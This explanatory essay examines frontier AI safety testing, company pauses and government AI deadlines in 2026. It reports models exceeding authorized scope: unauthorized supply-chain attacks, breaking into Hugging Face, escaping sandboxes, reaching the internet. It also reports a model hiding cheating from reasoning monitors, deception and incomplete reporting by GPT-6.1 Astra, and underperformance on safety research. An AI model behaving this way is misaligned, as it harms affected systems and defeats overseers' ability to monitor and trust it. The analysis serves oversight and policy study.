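Some evaluations measure whether a model could help people do serious harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for these abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High threshold until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

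A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. A model that fails a hacking task might succeed with better tools, more computing time or different instructions, so a hurried test tends to make a model look safer than it is. The company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* therefore call for evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities, typically during training, before release and after it. (METR is a nonprofit organization that tests AI models.)

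Adversarial testing, or *red teaming*, means trying to make the system fail. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to successive versions of the model, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Other tests examine how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that in 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 percent. Astra sometimes wrote in its reasoning that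 an action was out of bounds, then took it anyway.

GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed such an attack, but AISI ran fewer tests on it. A behavior that occurs in 6.3 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of not appearing in 46 runs (0.937^46), so seeing no attacks in a few dozen runs would not show that GPT-5.5 was much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the results describe the model rather than the product customers use.

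Testers have to attack those safeguards separately. The safeguards include programs that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch an agent's actions, and *sandboxes*, which are computing environments sealed off from other systems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

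### Testing before a company uses its own model

An AI model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI said more than 1,000 agents were involved, Eastern Eye reported. OpenAI now divides its work into research, use by its own employees, and outside release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review to decide whether a model can move from one stage to the next.

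Employees can give a model access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家. A flaw at this stage can therefore spread into the systems the company uses to build its next model. Outsiders also see less of this stage. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California and EU law in mind, applies to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

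At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar arrangements at Google DeepMind, which sent its response plans to internal councils, and Anthropic, which referred high-risk cases to its board and a separate trust. The executives who can reject the safety advice are also responsible for revenue, much as space shuttle managers were responsible for the flight schedule.

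### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The article quotes a current tester as saying that this was a time to be more cautious. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations faster, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

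Both accounts could be true. A developer can run thousands of automated tests overnight by using more computers, but experts still need time to read the results, design new attacks and work out why a model failed. The figures also measure different things. GPT-4's six months included training the model to refuse harmful requests, and the GPT-4o testers, who had access for "several months", began with unfinished versions. The days reported in 2025 were how long particular people had access. Testing time was probably cut by less than the headline figures suggest, but if a tester finds a serious problem on the fourth of five days, the company has almost no time to fix it and test again.

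Some outside evaluations have since become longer. In November 2026 Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire agreed to study OpenAI's models from inside the company, under a program that OpenAI describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

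The assessors can publish unfavorable findings, but OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

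OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to release its successor in October. At that pace, a four-month assessment would span two or three releases. Apollo's findings about how OpenAI trains its models could still apply to later models, but its test results may describe models that customers no longer use.

### Why nobody can schedule the end of testing

In the earlier software example, testers find and fix half of the remaining defects every two months. A manager who knows that rate can estimate the benefit of another month of testing. Developers of frontier AI can't make that estimate, partly because they haven't agreed on what result would be good enough.

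Other industries use *safety cases* for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company considers full safety cases an aspiration because each increase in capability brings complex new behavior, making it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

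On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies share a set of capability limits and prove they have adequate safeguards before exceeding one. They want to base the limits on *perplexity*, combined with other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

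perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. If the model always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity measures ability, so a company would still need other evidence that its safeguards work.

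The FDA published its 50 percent standard for Covid vaccines before any company had results. AI developers also publish safety frameworks, but can revise them. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A company may have good reasons for such a change, but it is also competing to release the next model.

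#### Tests that run out of range

Some tests are no longer hard enough to measure the most capable models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, counted in how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 METR said that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it could estimate only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Running the same tasks more times would not show whether a later model's horizon was 20 hours or 200.

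Harder tests take a long time to build. To be sure that a task takes a skilled person a month, testers may have to pay someone to work on it for a month. They then have to check that the task has no shortcuts and is scored correctly. A developer that commissions such a test only after finishing a model will wait months for a result.

#### Models that recognize a test

AISI warned that Astra might have behaved differently because of signs that its targets were simulated. The test would overstate the danger if the model attacks a simulated company more readily than a real one, and understate it if the model follows instructions more carefully when it detects a test. Repeating the same simulation doesn't show which is happening.

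More realistic tests would help, but they are more dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and anyone who gives an agent convincing targets and working tools needs a sandbox the agent can't escape. Building that sandbox and testing it with attacks takes time before the evaluation can start.

#### Repairs that hide a fault

Programmers can often fix a fault in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code and retesting that part. AI developers usually fix a model's behavior by training it further, which adjusts a vast number of weights at once and can change behavior that had already passed its tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's current head of safety systems, described a trade-off between behaviors in GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. The new model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence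 against the risk of unauthorized actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Suppose that a model starts with 20 known kinds of failure, and that each round of training fixes half of them but creates four new ones:

failures after a round = 0.5 × failures before it + 4

The number falls to 14, then 11, then 9.5, but never below 8, however many rounds the schedule allows. Repairs to ordinary software also create new faults, but programmers can usually separate old code from new well enough to find them.

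Training can also make a fault harder to see. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalized a model when its written reasoning mentioned cheating on programming tasks. The model learned to stop mentioning it but kept cheating. For this reason OpenAI now evaluates *monitorability*, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

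A clean retest is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. As an invented example, take a repair with a 60 percent chance of removing a fault, a 20 percent chance of changing nothing, and a 20 percent chance of removing the fault only in situations that resemble the test. A retest exposes an unchanged fault, so once the model has passed,

chance that the fault remains = 20 / (60 + 20) = 25 percent

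Repeating the test a thousand times leaves that figure at 25 percent. Testers need a different kind of test to lower it, and they may not know in advance what kind.

### The stops and delays of 2026

| Announced in 2026 | What the company stopped or postponed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August 31 | Anthropic: its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
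| September 25 | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 28 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |
| November 30 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's August pause. One was the Hugging Face break-in, and the other was that GPT-6 Astra did so well in early evaluations that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already stopped work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and it planned to have government agencies and independent groups test the model before release.

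Anthropic said on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk training environments and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. Its models had also escaped from tests. For example, Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library that Python programmers use.

On September 20 an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. IT之家 reports that the company has since built a control system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this saves little time if people still take two hours to decide to give the order.

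During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their actions. The exercise shows that a short pause can produce useful repairs, but only OpenAI judged when they were sufficient.

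GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test result holding up a release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done. In November OpenAI listed the model among the work it was holding back to meet its safety standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and that Jain had said it did worse on two safety evaluations. The newspaper didn't identify the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or what result would allow its release.

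Anthropic's six-week delay was different, because no test had failed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by chief executive Dario Amodei, set out the company's plans for pacing development. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur). Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, the agreement between a model's behavior and human intentions. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

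Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the training begins. It still argues that something moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### Pressure from rivals and investors

None of these companies had a political deadline, but each lost ground to competitors in the time it took. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and a six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of its lead.

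A company's executives have more reason to wait than the departing president in the earlier example, because they expect to still be there when a fault appears. In that example, launching early was worth 40 and waiting for tests was worth 85. With those values, a company that expects to stay in business would wait unless it thought a rival would use the delay to take more than about 53 percent of the later launch's value (1 − 40/85). It could easily think so if its customers can switch suppliers.

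Uncertainty about rivals makes this worse. OpenAI said that its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Two companies might each accept a delay if the other did the same, but neither can see the other's test results. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had warned in September that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives could make the risks of AI more acute.

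Investors add a separate pressure. Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026, warned in its filing for the listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It released new versions of two models ten days before the listing, while the training run it postponed wouldn't produce a product for months. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

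ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has yet tested that claim, and there is some evidence against it, since news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out a day before its annual developer conference, where it has presented new products. A lawsuit or another break-in can also be expensive, so investors have a reason to want more testing.

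Both companies want common rules, so that a cautious developer doesn't lose ground. Amodei has proposed that government agencies or licensed outside organizations test frontier models, and that regulators be able to block a release, a training run or internal use. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would set an earliest date for a step but no deadline. He estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so American companies could wait once without losing their lead. Repeated waits might erase it if Chinese developers did not adopt the same rule.

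## Government AI dates and what they could do to testing in a state-run project

The waiting period Amodei proposes would set the earliest date a step could be taken. The US government's dates for its own AI work are deadlines, and so far they apply to lists, plans, reports and one demonstration. None requires anyone to finish or skip a safety test.

### The Genesis Mission's calendar

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order President Trump signed on November 24, directs the energy secretary to build a computing platform where scientists can use AI models, federal data and the national laboratories' supercomputers together. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and sets deadlines by the number of days after the signing.

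| Day | Date | What the energy secretary owes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | A list of at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 | February 22, 2026 | An inventory of computing resources |
| 120 | March 24, 2026 | A first set of data and models, and a plan for adding more data securely |
| 240 | July 22, 2026 | A review of robotic laboratories |
| 270 | August 21, 2026 | A demonstration of the platform on at least one challenge |
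| One year | November 24, 2026 | A report to the president |

Only the step at day 120 concerns security, and it covers protecting data, with no requirement to test what an AI model might do. The secretary must also vet users and keep the platform up to federal cybersecurity standards, but those duties have no deadline. Staff therefore don't have to rush them, though a manager with six dated tasks will probably do the dated ones first. Some security testing went ahead without a deadline. Darío Gil, the mission's director, said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that teams had used AI to attack and defend their own systems "from day one".

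The order's dates don't seem to have been chosen for the political calendar. The 270-day deadline fell about ten weeks before the midterm elections, but the use of a round number of days from the signing is enough to explain the timing. The deadlines are also soft. The secretary only has to "seek to demonstrate" the platform if money is available, and nobody can sue over a missed date. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) adds that the order can't itself provide funding or legal authority.

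The Energy Department showed the Genesis Mission platform on July 22, a month early, at a summit in a Washington hotel. The audience saw a recorded video, which played after "several delays and false starts", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The video showed how a researcher could choose an AI model and start work without waiting for a purchase to go through. Some viewers were disappointed that the demonstration wasn't live.

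A recording shows that a system worked at least once, but not how it handles heavy traffic, which broke HealthCare.gov. The order also doesn't define an "initial operating capability", so the department could decide whether the video was enough. Still, the video was a fairly harmless way to meet the date, since the alternative was to rush an unfinished platform into use at the 342 institutions that had just won grants to work with it.

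The mission's larger goal is to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. That deadline, like Kennedy's, falls well after the president who set it leaves office, but the mission doesn't have funding on Apollo's scale. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft offers at most about $468 million for the mission.

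Others would like an earlier date. In Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute urges Trump to have the mission cure cancer "before the end of his term", then about 26 months away. He argues that computing power, rather than ideas, may now limit medical research. Even if he is right, a trial that checks whether patients are alive after five years could not finish by then, so this date would put more pressure on clinical trials than on AI testing. Thayer also wants developers to spend at least 75 percent of their computing power on serving users rather than building AI that improves itself, which might make the next few years safer.

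### The Super Intelligence Force's report

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to report to the president (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report is therefore due around February 12, 2027.

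The report is supposed to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The president's science advisers will contribute a study of three areas, one of which is whether developers can control their models and who is accountable for them. Citing a White House account, Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

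The deadline is for a document, which a team can finish on time by leaving things out. Here it may have to leave out some of the best evidence. Apollo Research's four-month study inside OpenAI, agreed in November, can't end before March. If the task force proposes standards for advanced models in February, it won't have those findings, and the standards could last long after the reason for hurrying has passed.

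A second product may matter more for safety. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. The task force is still studying whether the law should require companies to use it.

A requirement like that would probably need Congress to act, and control of Congress is about to change. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that Democrats won both houses in the November midterms. The new members take their seats about six weeks before the report is due. Clayton's panel has the narrower job of recommending improvements under powers the government already has. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him as saying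 that "The risk of not being first is high". An official who believes that has a reason to prefer standards that don't slow anyone down.

### Proposals for a national AGI project

The Genesis Mission's platform gives scientists access to AI models, including companies' frontier models. Neither the mission nor the task force is a state attempt to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

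The best-known proposal for a state-run AGI project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year.

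The commission named no year, but a program "dedicated to racing" in effect has a deadline, which is whenever China might reach the same goal. Since nobody knows when that is, the program's managers could never be sure they had time to spare. With a fixed date, they would at least know how much time they had for testing.

The commission recommended, in part, that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, which might reduce the need for a political deadline. If Congress committed the money for several years at the start, the program's head would have less need than Webb did for a public date to defend the program.

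The commission's definition of AGI leaves more room for argument. It describes systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that works as well as an ordinary accountant, lawyer and programmer might meet the first description but fall far short of the second. A president facing a deadline could use the first description to announce success.

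#### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organization Forethought considers what would happen if Western governments merged their countries' AGI efforts into one. It is very unsure whether this would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses bad, because it would concentrate too much power.

Forethought's reasoning about speed applies to testing. When several projects compete, each has an incentive to move fast and neglect safety. Merging them should remove most of that pressure, but Forethought lists reasons the effect could be smaller than it seems. Teams within one project may race each other, regulation could slow several projects without merging them, and competition can also push developers to outdo each other on safety.

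Rivalry with China could get worse. Forethought argues that merging the projects in order to beat China may make it politically harder to slow down during the crucial period between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, when the technology could first threaten humanity's survival. This could happen even if the merger has given the United States a bigger lead. A merged project would probably be harder to steal from, but China might also make more attempts. A political deadline would make slowing down harder still, because the government would be breaking a promise as well as losing ground to China.

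Even critics of centralization accept part of the case for it. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to keep safety standards high. Another argument for a single project is that it makes fewer attempts. Suppose that each project has a 5 percent chance of building a model that escapes control, and that the chances are independent. Four projects then have a combined risk of

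1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5 percent

compared with 5 percent for one. But if a deadline makes the single project cut its testing and its risk rises to 20 percent, it is more dangerous than the four were. (All these figures are invented, and real projects would make more than one attempt each.) So the benefit of merging depends on how the merged project is run, and Forethought likewise thinks researchers should work on the quality of whichever arrangement comes about.

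The idea of a state-run AI project also has supporters and opponents outside the research community. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of a few rich men. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says such calls come with every major technology. They disagree mostly about who should own AI, but a government or a private owner could set a date that leaves too little time for testing.

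### Trinity and the Potsdam conference

The Manhattan Project had a political date even though voters didn't know about the project and so couldn't be disappointed by it. In the summer of 1945 President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, outside Berlin, to discuss postwar Europe and the war against Japan. He wanted to know before the talks whether the United States had a working atomic bomb. According to the diary of Henry Stimson, the war secretary, Truman told him on June 6 that he had put the meeting off until July 15 to allow more time.

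The scientists first aimed to test the plutonium bomb on July 4, but some of its explosive parts were late. They settled on July 16 for the test, which they called Trinity and held in the New Mexico desert. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that they had been under "incredible pressure" to finish before the Potsdam conference.

Two days before the test, a trial firing of the explosives without the plutonium suggested that the bomb would fail. The physicist Hans Bethe reworked the theory and correctly concluded that the measurement couldn't have distinguished a good implosion from a bad one. It was lucky that someone could check so quickly. The chief meteorologist had preferred other days, and a thunderstorm delayed the firing by an hour and a half. The bomb went off at about 5:30 in the morning, and the news reached Truman that evening in Potsdam, where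 the conference was to open the next day.

The planners rushed a test to meet the date, which is less worrying than letting the date replace a test. But fallout reached ranches whose residents the Army had neither warned nor evacuated, and the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Waiting for better weather might have reduced the fallout. Haste was only part of the cause, and the planners also underestimated the danger and put secrecy first. They did have a serious reason to hurry, since people were dying every day in the war with Japan.

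Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. One difference is that the Trinity scientists knew within seconds that their bomb worked, whereas an AI model can pass every test and still have a fault that nobody thought to look for. So Trinity is poor evidence about how long AI testing should take. But it does show that secrecy can leave a political date in place while excluding the outsiders who might have objected to it.

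### A scenario for 2028

This scenario is hypothetical. No government has built frontier AI to a public deadline, so most of what follows is inferred from the rocket, website and reactor projects described earlier.

Suppose the president turns the Genesis Mission into a national AGI project in early 2027, using government supercomputers and contracts with the leading companies. He promises that the project will produce an AI that can do the work of a skilled researcher before the election on November 7, 2028. The promise looks achievable, with some time to spare, because OpenAI already aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The president's term ends on January 20, 2029.

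Suppose also that the finished model needs an outside assessment lasting four months (about 17 weeks), plus time to fix whatever the assessors find. The time available for both depends on when training ends.

| Training ends | Weeks to the election | Weeks to the handover |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2028 | 32 | 42 |
| End of August 2028 | 10 | 20 |
| End of October 2028 | 1 | 12 |

If the project matches OpenAI's target, it can do the assessment and still have 15 weeks for repairs before the vote. A five-month slip, modest by the standards of Artemis or missile defense, would leave ten weeks before the handover, enough for the assessment and only three weeks of repairs. If training ends after the election, the promise is already broken, so there is less reason to skip tests. The dangerous outcome is a model finished just in time to be announced before the election, without enough time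 to test it first.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that AI able to train its own successor without help could come as soon as the summer of 2027, depending on whom one asks. If it did, the 2028 date would put no pressure on the work, although competition with other developers still would.

#### What would give

In the middle case, training finishes at the end of August, with ten weeks to go. The managers could first reduce the scope by showing the model solving a few scientific problems, perhaps on video, instead of releasing it. The Genesis Mission's demonstration and the zero-power reactor tests suggest that officials would find this attractive, and for most technologies it is also the safest choice.

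Meeting a date with a demonstration instead of a release offers less protection with AI than with a reactor. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that a model in a demonstration, unlike a reactor at zero power, can do as much damage as it could after release. The demonstration is safe only if the sandbox contains the model, so the project would have to finish testing the sandbox beforehand, even if it postponed other work.

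The managers could also relax a threshold. Suppose the rules allow the model to take unauthorized actions in at most 1 percent of runs. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough runs without a single violation:

number of clean runs = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − allowed rate)

Testing a limit of 1 percent takes about 300 runs, and testing a limit of 3 percent takes about 100. Raising the limit makes the test easier to pass and cuts the number of runs by two-thirds. A manager could call the new limit more realistic, and it might be. But if the change comes in September 2028 because the model failed in August, outsiders should assume that the government's target date influenced the decision.

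Outside testing would be easy to drop. Assessors would need security clearances, which can take months, and the British institute that tested GPT-6 Astra belongs to a foreign government. Officials could cite secrecy without mentioning the schedule. The Missile Defense Agency's secrecy about its tests has already shut out critics, though nothing suggests that an election prompted it. Cleared scientists at the national laboratories could do some of the testing and would be a reasonable substitute if they didn't report to the people running the project.

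AI could speed up testing by running and scoring thousands of trials. But the newsletter *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlighted a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model is worse at checking AI than at building it, relying on that model will make testing fall further behind development.

#### Moving the date

The president could postpone. He can't run again, so he personally loses less from a delay than his party's candidate does. If the assessment were due to finish in late December, a president who mainly wanted the achievement on his record could wait for it, while the candidate would have wanted the achievement in October.

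January 20 is a harder limit. If the other party won the election, the new president would get the credit for anything the project finished later, or might cancel the project. If a model had finished training but three weeks were set aside for repairs, the outgoing president, like an agency head with an unfinished regulation, would be tempted to declare it ready, put it to work inside the government and leave any problems to the successor.

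The next president could switch the model off, but that might not undo the damage. Congress can repeal a midnight rule, and engineers can repair a website. Shutting down a model, however, doesn't recover stolen weights or remove code it has already helped write for the next model.

A schedule modeled on Apollo's would be more hopeful. A president who publicly promised only "before 2030" and kept 2028 as an internal target would give the project real room for delays. The project would also need someone like Webb, who saw the draft of Kennedy's speech in time to object.

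### The case for a state project

A state project might also test better than companies do, because it has no customers to lose and no share price to protect. A single Western project would also have no rival at home. It would still compete with China, but Amodei estimates a lead of six to 12 months, and a four-month assessment would use between a third and two-thirds of it. The project could accept that loss at least once, though it would be large. Without commercial competition, a national project might be slower and safer than OpenAI and Anthropic are now, even with an election approaching.

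The state can also order everyone to stop. When OpenAI paused its training in September 2026, its competitors didn't have to. A president in charge of the only project could halt it at every site with one instruction. This is a strong argument for a state-run project if the president hears about the problem, which NASA's top officials in 1986 did not, and is willing to act. In the scenario, though, the president who could stop the project is also the one who promised the date. With several companies, one company's executives may be more cautious than the president.

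The third advantage is that Congress could set the criteria in law, where neither a company nor a president could quietly revise them. Legislators are already working on rules for private developers. Hashim and colleagues reported that in November 2026 California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which covers the catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. A federal project could fall outside some of these protections, because a state generally can't regulate the federal government directly. Moving the work from companies into a national project could therefore reduce outside checks on it unless Congress passed a law covering the project.

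Congress would have some leverage over such a project. A president can veto a bill on AI safety, but a project this large would need annual funding, and Congress can attach conditions to that funding. The railroads' second braking extension is a useful example. A similar condition for AI might forbid connecting a new model to outside networks until an official who doesn't report to the project certifies the test results to Congress.

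The law shouldn't name particular tests, because models can improve beyond what a test can measure, as they have with METR's, faster than Congress usually amends a statute. Congress could instead set a maximum rate of unauthorized actions, for example, and let the certifying official choose new tests as models improve. It could also leave out a completion date. A president who announced one could then miss it without breaking the law, but still couldn't legally connect the model before it was certified.
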